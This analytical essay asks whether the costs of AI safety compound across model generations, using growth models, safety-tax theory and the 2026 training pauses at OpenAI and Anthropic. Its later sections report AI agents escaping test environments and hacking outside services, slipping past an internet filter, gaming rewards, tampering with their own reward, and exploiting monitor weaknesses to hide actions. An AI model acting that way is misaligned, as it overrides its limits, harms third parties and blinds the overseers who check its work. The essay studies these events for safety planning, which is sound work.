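Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research. The fraction χ is how much of that gain gets through testing, integration and deployment into the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small gain in one development cycle leads to a bigger gain in the next if R is above 1, and fades if R is below 1.

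The delay τ is the length of one cycle, the time an improvement takes to lead to better research. However many researchers and computers a developer has, a small gain can't grow faster than ln(R)/τ, or a factor of R per cycle. With an R of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a 1% advantage can grow to at most 1.5% after six months and 2.25% after a year. Adding a month of checks to each cycle would lengthen it to seven months. Losses compound in the same way, so when R is above 1, the loss from a single small sacrifice grows even if the developer never makes another.

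Burtsev's scenarios suggest that a given lag could matter much more if progress accelerates. He marks two points on his capability scale, one for AI with broad competence across important tasks and one for AI far beyond that. Without research feedback, getting from the first point to the second takes 72 years, so a half-year lag would make little difference. With the strongest feedback he considers, it takes less than half a year, so a developer half a year behind would reach the first point only after its rival had passed the second.

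Alignment work could also lower χ, which might be worse than a delay. A careful developer that throws away AI-written research it can't verify passes on less of each gain. Suppose a/σ is 1.2 for both developers, but the rival passes on 90% of its gains and the careful developer 80%. The rival's R is then 1.08 and the careful developer's is 0.96, so small gains build on each other at the rival and fade at the careful developer. The earlier examples gave both developers the same p and let only k differ, which put them on the same path at different speeds. If being careful also lowers p, the careful developer may never accelerate as its rival does. But checks that catch mistakes could raise χ, since faulty research doesn't help to build a better model.

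### How strong the feedback is now

Nobody has measured R directly, and Burtsev says his values are illustrative. But there are estimates of a closely related number, r, which Forethought defines as the number of times software doubles in capability when the total research done on it doubles. Once AI did all of the research, growth would accelerate if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1.

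If twice as many researchers do twice as much work, the exponent in the growth equation is p = 2 − 1/r. When r is 0.7, p is 0.57, and the ratio between a rival and a careful developer whose k is 10% lower settles at 1.28. When r is 0.9, the ratio settles at 2.6, and when r is 1.2, it never settles.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. For image recognition, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs. Allowing for improvements that these figures miss, Forethought guesses that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. It lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 if the supply of computers is fixed, since some past progress must have come from adding computers. In its other paper, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to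 3.6, and gives roughly even odds that software improvements alone would sustain accelerating progress.

Chan and colleagues rely on a separate set of estimates for three areas of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. Only one of the three has a 90% interval entirely above 1. The estimates use the number of published authors as a crude proxy for research effort. They also come from years in which computing power was growing fast, which probably makes them too high. Leaving out improvements made after the main training run probably makes them too low.

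Using the averages of those estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI took over all of the research, software would at first double in 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take 76% as long as the last, which corresponds to a p of 1.39. After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

 

By then, a careful developer with a 10% lower k would be less than two months behind, but its rival would be about 6.2 times as capable. At a constant pace, the same disadvantage over the same 17 months would make the rival only 1.3 times as capable.

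AI does not do all of the research yet, so an r above 1 would not mean that growth is already accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues test whether it is, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying effective compute by 2.7 has added about 6.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points have to multiply research effort by about 2.7, which is a gain of roughly 15% per point.

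The actual figure seems to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration.

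Even 9% is probably too high an average, because the fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate and applies only to their labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles the research effort, which is about 4% per point. But an average over 16 points hides any recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. Anthropic's staff have since informally reported a 12-fold speed-up, which would bring the average closer to the threshold, although newer models have presumably added points too. Chan and colleagues also write that the gains are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite Cunningham's paper for this, so theirs is not independent evidence.

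If acceleration starts, it may not extend to everything AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to begin in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than in messier work. A careful developer could then find its rival a hundred times better at improving algorithms but only slightly better at most other things. How much this gap mattered would depend on whether the narrow skills eventually led to broader ones.

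It will be hard to tell when the threshold has been crossed. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled in pace does not settle whether it has, because extra computers and staff can speed up research without strengthening the feedback. Burtsev adds that a loop just past the threshold would at first look like ordinary acceleration. The gap between developers would be no better as a warning. After a year in the invented example, the ratio was 1.07 with fading growth, 1.11 with constant growth and 1.21 with growth about to explode, and current benchmarks could easily miss differences that small.

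## Which alignment costs are paid once, and which does every successor pay again?

Even when the gap itself is too small to measure, a developer can work out which of its alignment costs are likely to widen it. It needs to know whether it will have to pay again for the next model, and whether paying lowers that model's starting point or slows the research that leads to it. A cost compounds only if both are true, since a single delay and a loss that isn't inherited each leave a gap of constant size. (If research feedback is strong enough, even a one-off loss grows, as in Burtsev's model with R above 1. The examples here assume that it isn't.)

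### Five costs put to the test

| Alignment cost | Does each new model need it again? | Effect on the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| Research into a reusable training method | Mostly not | Slows research once |
| A pause for tests before each release | Yes | None, unless the pause also covers use inside the company |
| A filter on customers' use | Yes | None directly |
| Limits on AI researchers inside the laboratory | Yes | Slows research |
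| A training constraint that keeps reasoning readable | Yes | May lower the starting point and slow research |

If a developer takes its researchers off other work for a month to find a training method that makes models more honest, its next model may arrive a month late, but later models can reuse the method. If applying it adds two days to each generation, those days take fifteen generations to add up to a month. The greater danger is that the method stops working on stronger models. Researchers would then have to find a new one for each generation, and the research delay would recur.

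A pause before release delays sales, but if staff can use the new model while testers examine it, work on its successor continues and the developer loses only revenue. If the pause also covers internal use, as under Anthropic's 14-day rule, it slows research somewhat, and the developer pauses again for every later model.

Developers may also have to repeat the full tests for each new model, rather than save effort by checking only what has changed since the last one. *SAHOO* (2026) describes a system for keeping a model aligned while it repeatedly improves itself. At every cycle, the system measures how far the current model has drifted from the first one, because comparing each model only with its predecessor could hide a slow drift. If every model drifted 1% further and the alarm went off at 5%, comparisons with the predecessor would never set it off, but a comparison with the first model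 would do so at the fifth cycle.

A filter that blocks customers' dangerous requests has to cover every model a company sells, but the company's own researchers can work without it, so it doesn't directly affect the next model's starting point or the speed of research. It may still affect them indirectly, because customers who dislike the filter may go to a rival, leaving the company with less money for computers.

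Limits on the AI systems that do a developer's research are the clearest case of a cost that compounds, since they apply to the work that produces the next model. A developer might make these systems wait for human approval before they start a training run, or cut them off from the internet. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to get useful work safely out of AI that might not be trustworthy. Its *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* suggests one measure of the cost, serial speed, which is how fast the developer progresses compared with how fast it would if it ignored the risks from its own AI.

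Redwood gives the example of a safety measure that sets a developer back as much as a 20% slowdown of all its computing power and labour. After five years at four-fifths of a rival's speed, the developer would be a year behind. If the rival's capability quadruples every six months, the rival would then be sixteen times as capable. If the measure instead made only labour 20% less productive, and labour and experiments matter equally, research would slow by about 11%.

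These limits probably delay work proportionally more as AI gets faster. An hour's wait for approval adds 10% to a ten-hour task but doubles the length of a one-hour task. According to a comment under Redwood Research's post, AI agents are also getting better at hacking, and many of the systems that monitor them are open to attack. If so, developers would have to keep strengthening the limits to get the same protection.

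The last example is chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. A person or another AI can read it and may notice a bad plan before the model acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that this opportunity may not last. Training that rewards only the final answer does nothing to keep the reasoning legible, and training on the reasoning itself can make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision. Some researchers are also designing models that can do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words.

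A developer that wants readable reasoning may have to forgo some of these methods for every model it trains. If the methods would have produced better AI researchers, later models will also be worse, because weaker researchers helped build them. If a design that reasons without words can ultimately reach greater capability, the developer's models will remain less capable than those of a rival that uses it, for as long as the developer refuses to do the same.

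*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes an extra step after the main training, meant to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor without substantially reducing its abilities. Every new model would need this step, but it should be a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a whole class of designs. The paper acknowledges that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to produce reasoning that looks open while hiding what matters, so the developer would presumably have to test for that in each generation too.

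In Redwood's model, a developer chooses the measures that add the most safety for their cost. In a lineage, that cost has to include the cost to every successor, so a single long pause can cost less than a small slowdown that recurs. Redwood also points out that a company under pressure from regulators or the public will do whatever satisfies them, which may not be what reduces risk most. Outsiders can see a delayed release more easily than a restriction inside the laboratory. Their pressure might therefore lead the company to choose measures whose costs don't compound but which do little about the dangers of using a new model internally.

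### When the cost changes with capability

The same alignment problem can take much more money or research time to solve at one level of capability than at another. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) treats the amount of safety a technology needs as a function of its capability. Safety and capability can both be measured in dollars or months of research, and the safety tax is the total spent on safety divided by the total spent on capability.

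Cotton-Barratt calls a problem "once-and-done" if spending can stop rising after someone finds a solution. Fire-resistant materials, for example, also work in buildings much larger than their inventors had in mind. If a solution takes 100 months of research, the tax is 10% when capability research totals 1,000 months and 1% when it totals 10,000.

Safety spending has to keep rising when a problem is ongoing, as in computer security, where new infrastructure brings new ways to attack it. Many problems have both a one-time part and an ongoing part. For example, error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but using them still reduces efficiency a little every time.

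Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to start low, rise to a peak and then settle at a long-run level. It starts low because a weak technology needs little protection. As the technology advances, developers have to research safeguards as well as run them. Once there is nothing left to discover, they only have to run them. There could be several peaks, or no peak above the long-run level if the safety research finishes early enough.

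A temporary peak in safety work causes different problems for competing developers than a high long-run level does. Suppose safety work doubles the length of three six-month generations and adds no time afterwards. The careful developer ends up 18 months, or three generations, behind its rival. If each generation is four times as capable as the last, the rival is then 64 times as capable. To avoid this, the careful developer needs either an 18-month lead or an agreement that holds for the three years it takes to build its three slower generations.

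Now suppose there is no peak, but every generation takes 2% longer. After five years, the careful developer has lost only about five weeks, and it would need more than 75 years to lose 18 months. But an agreement to share the delay would have to last as long as the competition does.

Cotton-Barratt guesses that the height of the peak matters most for coordination, followed in order by how suddenly it comes, how long it lasts and the long-run level. Keeping everyone paying a tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be relatively easy, but coordination would be very hard if safety ever needed a thousand times as much spending as capability. The two examples support ranking the peak first for any period a company is likely to plan for, but not if AI shortens generations so much that hundreds fit into a few years.

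Cotton-Barratt thinks the peak for AI will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. By then, AI may be doing much of the research. Cotton-Barratt's follow-up essay, *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), argues that automated research could change the conditions in which even more powerful systems arrive, so speeding up beneficial uses of AI beforehand might have a large effect. For instance, an AI that was especially good at safety research could lower the peak before the most dangerous systems existed.

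### Is a 1% cost low enough?

Paul Christiano's essay *Scalable AI control* sets a standard for how much extra effort alignment should take. (Christiano uses "AI control" for roughly what the field now calls alignment.) A technique is scalable if it keeps working as AI becomes more capable, without needing a stream of new inventions. Christiano would be happy with a technique that made future systems 1% harder to deploy, or with one that took a fixed amount of work whenever developers put existing AI methods to a new use.

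One of Christiano's examples of a technique that fails is a button that lets a user reward an AI for doing what it was asked, such as planning a party. Once the AI plans parties better than the user, the user can only reward plans that look good, and the AI may learn to manipulate or threaten the user to get its reward. Developers would have to keep doing more work to stay in control.

Another is to train a self-driving car by copying human drivers. People take hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, so the car would copy the delay and could never become much better than a person. Over successive generations of AI, the button would require new research each time, while copying humans would limit capability.

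Under the 1% standard, the gap grows slowly even if every model inherits all the earlier losses. If each generation loses another 1%, the rival is 1.1 times as capable after 10 generations and 2.7 times as capable after 100. It would need about 230 generations to become ten times as capable, which is more than a century at two generations a year.

A 1% slowdown matters more when growth is explosive. In the earlier example with p = 1.5, a developer that was 10% slower was 119 times weaker than its rival after 1.98 years, and one that was 1% slower would be 4 times weaker.

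Whether a constant amount of work is acceptable depends on whether more staff or computers can get it done faster. Suppose the work takes up 10% of the first generation's budget, lengthens that generation by 10%, and stays the same size while budgets quadruple every generation. The slowdown falls to 2.5% in the second generation and 0.6% in the third, and the total delay never exceeds 24 days. But a bigger budget doesn't shorten a test that takes a fixed time, like the two-week check in the earlier example.

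Christiano later proposed a stricter standard, under which the fraction of resources spent on alignment falls towards zero as AI becomes more powerful. Even this doesn't guarantee that the gap stays bounded. If the slowdown is 10% in the first generation, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third and so on, the total delay grows without limit. In practice the delay would hardly matter, because with six-month generations the developer would be less than two months late after 10 generations and about three months late after 100.

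### Does the payment ever end?

Some researchers think alignment will always carry some cost, because it requires keeping people involved, and people are slower and more expensive than AI. Others add that an aligned AI has to be more complicated than one with a simple goal, and that every redesign risks losing the alignment.

How much this matters depends on the size of the alignment tax. Vivek Hebbar distinguishes a world where nobody knows how to build a safe, general and broadly superhuman AI from one where somebody does but it needs more computing power. Hebbar isn't concerned if the extra computing power is below 0.001%. Even if each generation lost that much capability and its successors fully inherited the loss, the capability ratio would take about 69,000 generations to reach 2. If the extra computing power is between 1% and a hundredfold, and several developers remain in competition,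 the tax is the central problem. It stops mattering if one group's lead is larger than the tax and the group uses that lead to end the dangerous period.

Whether the alignment tax is perpetual came up in an online exchange about gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose power little by little as AI replaces them in the economy and government. One participant imagined two groups, only one of which insisted that its humans stay in charge. Whichever group had more power after a week would survive. The participant predicted that the group without this requirement would survive, with no humans in power. A critic replied that the disagreement was really about whether the tax is perpetual or whether "a one time tax gets you somewhere".

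The critic then gave a worked example with two AI companies. Company A wants power only for the AI systems descended from its own, while company B wants people to keep control of as many resources as possible. At the start of a period of very rapid progress, B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and whichever company is in front wins everything.

If alignment is already solved, B's AI can seek power as effectively as A's while still leaving the long-run decisions to people, so B has almost a 50% chance of winning. If alignment isn't solved, B takes an extra month to work on it. The critic guesses that B then has a 50% chance of solving it, partly by relying on AI systems it was too rushed to check properly. B also has to have started more than a month ahead to win the race, and the probability of that is 2/6. Its overall chance is 2/6 × 1/2 =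 1/6, which is a third of what it was but far from hopeless.

The result depends heavily on B having to delay only once. If B needed a month's delay in each of two generations for the same 50% chance of success, its overall chance would be 1/12. If it needed a month in each of three, it could never win, because its lead is never more than three months. The delay also has to greatly improve B's chance of aligning its AI. B would win half of the races without the delay, so the extra month is worthwhile only if that chance would otherwise be less than a third.

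The critic accepts that B's AI might fail to align its successors, but counts this as a single reduction in B's chances. Yet the critic also thinks values may drift unless developers accept a substantial and long-lasting tax, which comes close to conceding the perpetual view. The one-time view holds only if the first well-aligned models take over keeping later ones aligned, at little extra cost. OpenAI admits it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, which suggests that nobody can count on this yet.

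Another objection in the exchange was that people would remain a burden even if alignment were solved. Suppose one company employs a person for $5,000 a month and five AI workers for another $5,000, while its competitor spends all $10,000 on ten AI workers. Investors will prefer the competitor. The critic answered that keeping people alive is cheap, since feeding everyone costs around 1% of the world's output. The reply was that keeping people as comfortable as they are today would take far more.

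Whether the number of human overseers has to grow with the company matters more for compounding. One overseer at $5,000 a month takes up half the budget of the company in the example, but only 0.5% of a monthly budget of $1 million. Oversight therefore takes a smaller share of the budget as the company grows if one overseer is still enough, but not if every five AI workers need another overseer.

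### Spending heavily on a few tasks

A developer might reduce a recurring cost by paying it only where it matters most. Gooen (2026) proposes in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* using very expensive, very safe AI agents for the small share of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. If 0.1% of actions cost 100 times as much as before and the rest cost the same, the total cost is 0.999 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099 times the original, an overall tax of about 10%.

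The extra money could pay for more checking while the agent works, or for a separate model that its developer has vetted more thoroughly. Gooen suggests identifying the obvious critical tasks first, such as developing leading AI models or moving a large company's database. Companies could also arrange their work so that fewer tasks are critical, just as they give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and make everyone else send requests. Governments might reserve certain AI development decisions for approved agents.

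The total cost depends heavily on the share of tasks that are critical. Gooen's summary gives that share as less than 1%, but at 1% and the same hundredfold cost per task, the total almost doubles. It also almost doubles if critical tasks are still 0.1% of all actions but each is ten times as large as an ordinary one.

A lineage faces a further difficulty because Gooen's examples of critical work include developing new models. Suppose a tenth of a company's actions are AI research, and that tenth includes all of its critical actions. The company as a whole then pays 10% more, but its research costs almost twice as much. With a fixed research budget, Gan's square-root rule would imply that research slows by about 29%. A cost that looks small across the company could therefore still compound quickly.

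Gooen anticipates two objections. The idea may be obvious, since people already spend more on safety where the stakes are higher, and risk may be spread across too many tasks for anyone to concentrate the spending on a few. Gooen doubts the second but is open to persuasion.

In the discussion under *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, a reader asks how the top few per cent of tasks are ranked. If they are ranked by risk, the reader says, developers already run automatic filters on every request and watch their strongest models most closely. The reply is that those filters mainly refuse openly dangerous questions, such as how to build a bomb, and don't make an agent more reliable when it works on an important database.

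The objection that risk may be spread out seems more serious when AI builds AI. An untrustworthy model could influence its successor without access to a critical decision, by making small changes across thousands of routine jobs, such as sorting training data or writing tests. The expensive agents might never look at any of this work.

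## How large are the costs that developers bear now?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their AI training while they strengthened the safeguards around it. We know roughly how long these pauses lasted, so they give some idea of how large a slowdown (s in the earlier formulas) a real developer accepts. The conversions here are rough because measuring s or the capability sacrifice c exactly would require a company to train the same leading model twice, with and without the safeguards, which would be extremely expensive.

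### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results on tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller-scale training then continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). That hold lasted at least 24 days if it began with the two-week pause, or closer to six weeks if it began soon after the July incident.

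On 7 August, OpenAI also slowed work on Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading laboratory has committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. Eleven days later, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and safety and alignment work went first. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not say how long the delays were.

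A second pause followed in September. An agent in training found a gap in the filter that should have kept it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company also decided never to resume training the model involved. The other work restarted on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's count of 11 days from the start of the pause.

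*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic was the second leading laboratory to reveal such a pause. After its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, the company stopped reinforcement learning in its higher-risk environments (the sets of tasks and tools in which a model trains) for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes two earlier interruptions. In February, the company threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had begun to earn rewards by fooling the training process. In April, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system for checking them.

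The table shows these interruptions as shares of a six-month generation and as points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year. The last row is the postponement that Anthropic announced in November. The table omits the April freeze because a freeze on changes doesn't stop training.

| Interruption | Length | Share of a six-month generation | Index points |
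|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards training, February | 3 days | 2% | 0.1 |
| OpenAI pauses training on models for release, summer | 14 days | 8% | 0.6 |
| OpenAI holds back its largest run, until 28 August | 24 to 42 days | 13% to 23% | 1.0 to 1.7 |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk environments, summer | 21 to 42 days (a guess at "several weeks") | 11% to 23% | 0.9 to 1.7 |
| OpenAI pauses again, September | 11 days | 6% | 0.5 |
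| Anthropic postpones its next model, November | at least 42 days | at least 23% | at least 1.7 |

OpenAI's two summer rows probably overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. Under Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, 0.6 points corresponds to about 9% more effective compute, and 1.7 points to about 30%. A rival that kept working through a six-week standstill would therefore end it only 1.7 points ahead on the index, but with about 1.3 times the careful developer's effective compute.

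### Why the conversion is uncertain

All of these rows assume that progress stopped completely, and it didn't. A better estimate is

s = d × q / T

where d is the length of the pause, q is the share of progress that stopped and T is the length of a generation. We don't know q for any of the pauses, and even T is debatable. OpenAI released the first model it rated "High" for hacking ability in February and rated Astra "Critical" in September, with GPT-5.6 in between. Depending on which of these count as generations, T could be three or four months, or seven. If we allow anything from three months to a year, and suppose that between a quarter and all of the progress stopped, a two-week pause is a slowdown of between 1% and 15%.

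The true figure could be near the bottom of that range if staff and computers moved to other useful work. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, other models used about 85% of the computing power Astra lost. Anthropic paused only its higher-risk environments. If these accounted for a fifth of its progress, a four-week pause would have delayed the company by less than six days, or 3% of a six-month generation.

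But q can also be greater than 1. If the run that OpenAI abandoned in September had already been going for three weeks, the company lost those three weeks of work as well as the 11 days, except for what its researchers had learned.

Release dates are weak evidence of how much a pause delays a developer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at about the time it disclosed its pause, but the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that the model had probably finished training well before then, and that the company had spent the last few weeks clearing it for release. Any delay would then show up in a later model. The commentary also says the pause in training environments was plausibly a much bigger setback than a separate pause in hacking tests, since the tests don't improve a model.

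*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's safety report, quotes OpenAI as saying that a new internal model, in training since 28 August, had shown "unprecedented performance" on its benchmarks. The new model may come from the run that OpenAI had held back, because that run restarted on the same day. According to the commentary, OpenAI set a swarm of 10,000 agents to work on a famous mathematical problem on 1 September, and they finished on 5 September, when the model had been in training for only eight days.

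If it was the same run, the hold delayed a large jump in ability, so an average of 15 points a year is a poor guide to the gap during the hold. Suppose the jump was five points and came 24 days late. The company would have been up to five points below where it could have been for those 24 days, although the average rate implies a loss of only one point. Most of the gap would have closed afterwards.

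The pauses were one-time delays, but some of the restrictions have outlasted them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI now trains its most capable models without any internet access, and will do so until it thinks its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environments the company built instead. By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, its standard process from training to release included containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring.

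A model trained without access to the live internet may be worse at using it, but how much worse is unknown. The effect of Anthropic's rule that a new frontier model must wait 14 days before it works on future models is easier to quantify. The wait recurs with each such model and takes up at most 8% of a six-month generation. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from every developer would take up a third to a half of a generation, but a rule that applies to every developer adds little to the gap between a careful developer and its rival.

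### What share of computing power goes to safety?

A developer that gives up 10% of its research computing power loses less than 10% of its research speed, because it can cut its least useful experiments first. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) again assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, an elasticity of 0.5. If a developer gives up a fraction f of its computing power, its speed falls to √(1−f) of what it was, and each generation takes 1/√(1−f) times as long.

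| Research computing power given up | Loss of research speed | Extra length of each generation |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 10.6% | 11.8% |
| One third | 18.4% | 22.5% |

The only measured share in the table is the 6% that Anthropic devoted to safety work in one week of July 2026. The results depend on the elasticity, which nobody knows precisely. Giving up 10% would slow research by 2.6% if the elasticity were 0.25, and by 7.6% if it were 0.75.

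Pledges and proposals tend to be larger. Gan cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the alignment of superintelligent AI, to be used over four years. That amount was fixed, so it becomes a small share if the total grows quickly. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every six months, the pledged amount would be 5% of the total after one year and about 1.3% after two.

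The computing power for safety also doesn't have to come out of research. In Gan's baseline, a laboratory uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% to serve customers. If extra safety work uses only computing power that would have served customers, the laboratory reaches every level of capability on the original date, so s is zero. In one case Gan works through, customers lose about 11.5% of the service they would have had over an 18-month period of rapid progress. If the chance of catastrophe started at 75%, the extra safety work would cut it to 51%. These risks are assumptions, not forecasts, but they illustrate that a developer could reduce risk a lot without falling behind in research.

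Shifting computing power from customers to safety would mainly make customers unhappy, and perhaps later leave less money for computers. Customers may not have much to give up. Gan calculates from one laboratory's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to things other than paying customers. Moving 5% of the total into safety would therefore take almost a fifth of the customers' share if it all came from them. Taking the same amount from the other 73% would slow research by about 3.5%, if all of that were research.

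OpenAI now continuously uses automated monitors to check what its models do during training and testing, and more powerful models to investigate anything suspicious. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work, though the figure varies widely between workloads. If half of a developer's research computing power went to monitored work, the same research would need 10% more computing power. With a fixed budget and Gan's elasticity, each generation would then take 4.9% longer, or 9.5% longer if all the work were monitored.

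A developer that used 6% of its research computing power for safety and monitored half the remainder would take about 8% longer on each generation, before counting any pauses. That is close to the 10% used in the earlier examples. But the 6% and the monitoring figure come from different companies, and a rival would probably do some monitoring too, if only to stop its agents from breaking things. The difference in s between two real developers must therefore be smaller than the full delay from either one's safeguards.

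Safety work also takes people's time. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. This mainly held back products rather than research. But some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security, which probably slowed the next model.

It is hard to tell whether such costs will grow faster than developers' budgets. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could vet them, because a person had to judge every environment that automatic checks flagged. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, which would let the safeguards grow with the models. If people still have to settle the difficult cases,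 they could become the bottleneck even if developers can afford the computing power.

### What safety training costs on benchmarks

Benchmark evidence suggests that c is usually small, with worrying exceptions. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) brings together several experiments that compare a model's scores before and after safety training. Niu and colleagues (2026) trained models for safety while blocking changes that would interfere with their other abilities. Safety improved, and scores fell by less than 1% on most benchmarks, with mathematics and coding as exceptions. Mou and colleagues (2025) used low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts training to a small set of adjustments, and kept the drop in scores within 1%. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that safety training harmed reasoning more than other abilities.

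The exceptions matter because a model needs mathematics, coding and reasoning to do AI research, so a loss there may be inherited.

Young also offers a theory of why safety training harms some abilities more than others. Young assumes that safety and every other ability correspond to directions in the space of numbers a model uses to represent information. An ability's tax rate is the squared cosine of the angle between its direction and the safety direction. At a right angle the rate is zero, so training can improve safety without affecting the ability. At 60 degrees the rate is 0.25, and training that leaves the ability unchanged can achieve √(1−0.25), or about 87%, of the safety gain otherwise possible with the same amount of change to the model.

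The theory implies that some of the tax could disappear as models grow. Small models store many abilities in few dimensions, so unrelated abilities overlap. With 100 abilities unrelated to safety, this accidental overlap adds about 0.1 to the combined tax rate in a model with 1,000 dimensions and about 0.01 in one with 10,000. Its effect doesn't shrink if the number of abilities grows as fast as the model, and overlap that comes from the nature of the tasks remains at every size. Developers could test this by plotting the loss on each task against model size. Young derives the theory from assumptions about how models store information, and presents the earlier experiments as consistent with it, not as evidence for it.

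The tax can also be negative. In Young's theory, this happens when making a model more capable also makes it safer, and the older experiments that Canale cites found gains in larger models. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra is also considerably better at hacking. This doesn't establish that Astra's tax is negative, because Astra is a newer and stronger model and we don't know what it would have scored with less safety training.

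Benchmark losses are hard to convert into lost time because scores rise at very different speeds on different tests. Losing one point sets a developer back about five weeks on a test where the best score rises by 10 points a year, but only about one week where it rises by 50. A loss of "less than 1%" is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, at least on tests where progress is slow.

What developers lose by keeping a model's written reasoning readable is even harder to measure. Anthropic tries not to train on that reasoning, but it discovered in the spring that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs, and it added technical protections during the April freeze. Adding them took engineering time, but that doesn't show how much ability the company gives up by avoiding such training. To find out, it would have to train a model on its reasoning on purpose and see how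 much better the model became.

### Carelessness takes time too

The earlier calculations use a rival that never loses a day to safety, but real developers do, partly because things go wrong. OpenAI paused in the summer and again in September, both times after security failures. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, or 14% of a six-month generation, not counting the longer hold on its largest run. The company has since reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Business Standard reports that OpenAI also used a vast amount of computing power to have AI agents search its training environments for weaknesses.

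More careful training might prevent some of these incidents. Anthropic tested this by deliberately training a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's released models. Anthropic suspects that its work on training environments prevented worse incidents. It has an interest in thinking so, but the experiment does support the claim that skipping this work is risky.

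We can put the price of incidents into the slowdown. Let P be the expected number of serious incidents per generation and D the number of days each one costs. The careful developer's net slowdown is then about

s − (P_rival − P_careful) × D / T

Suppose careful work lengthens a 183-day generation by 5%, or about nine days. Suppose also that each incident delays a developer by 25 days, and that the careful developer has 0.3 incidents per generation while its rival has 0.6. The careful developer then loses 7.5 fewer days to incidents on average, which reduces its net slowdown from 5% to 0.9%. If it avoided incidents altogether, it would gain about six days on its rival in each generation. These incident rates are invented, and a few months of incidents at two companies are far too little data to estimate the real ones.

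The saving depends on the rival noticing its incidents. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more breaches, and so may pause more often. Anthropic found its July incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A developer with worse monitoring could lose less time to incidents for years, until it had an incident too large to miss.

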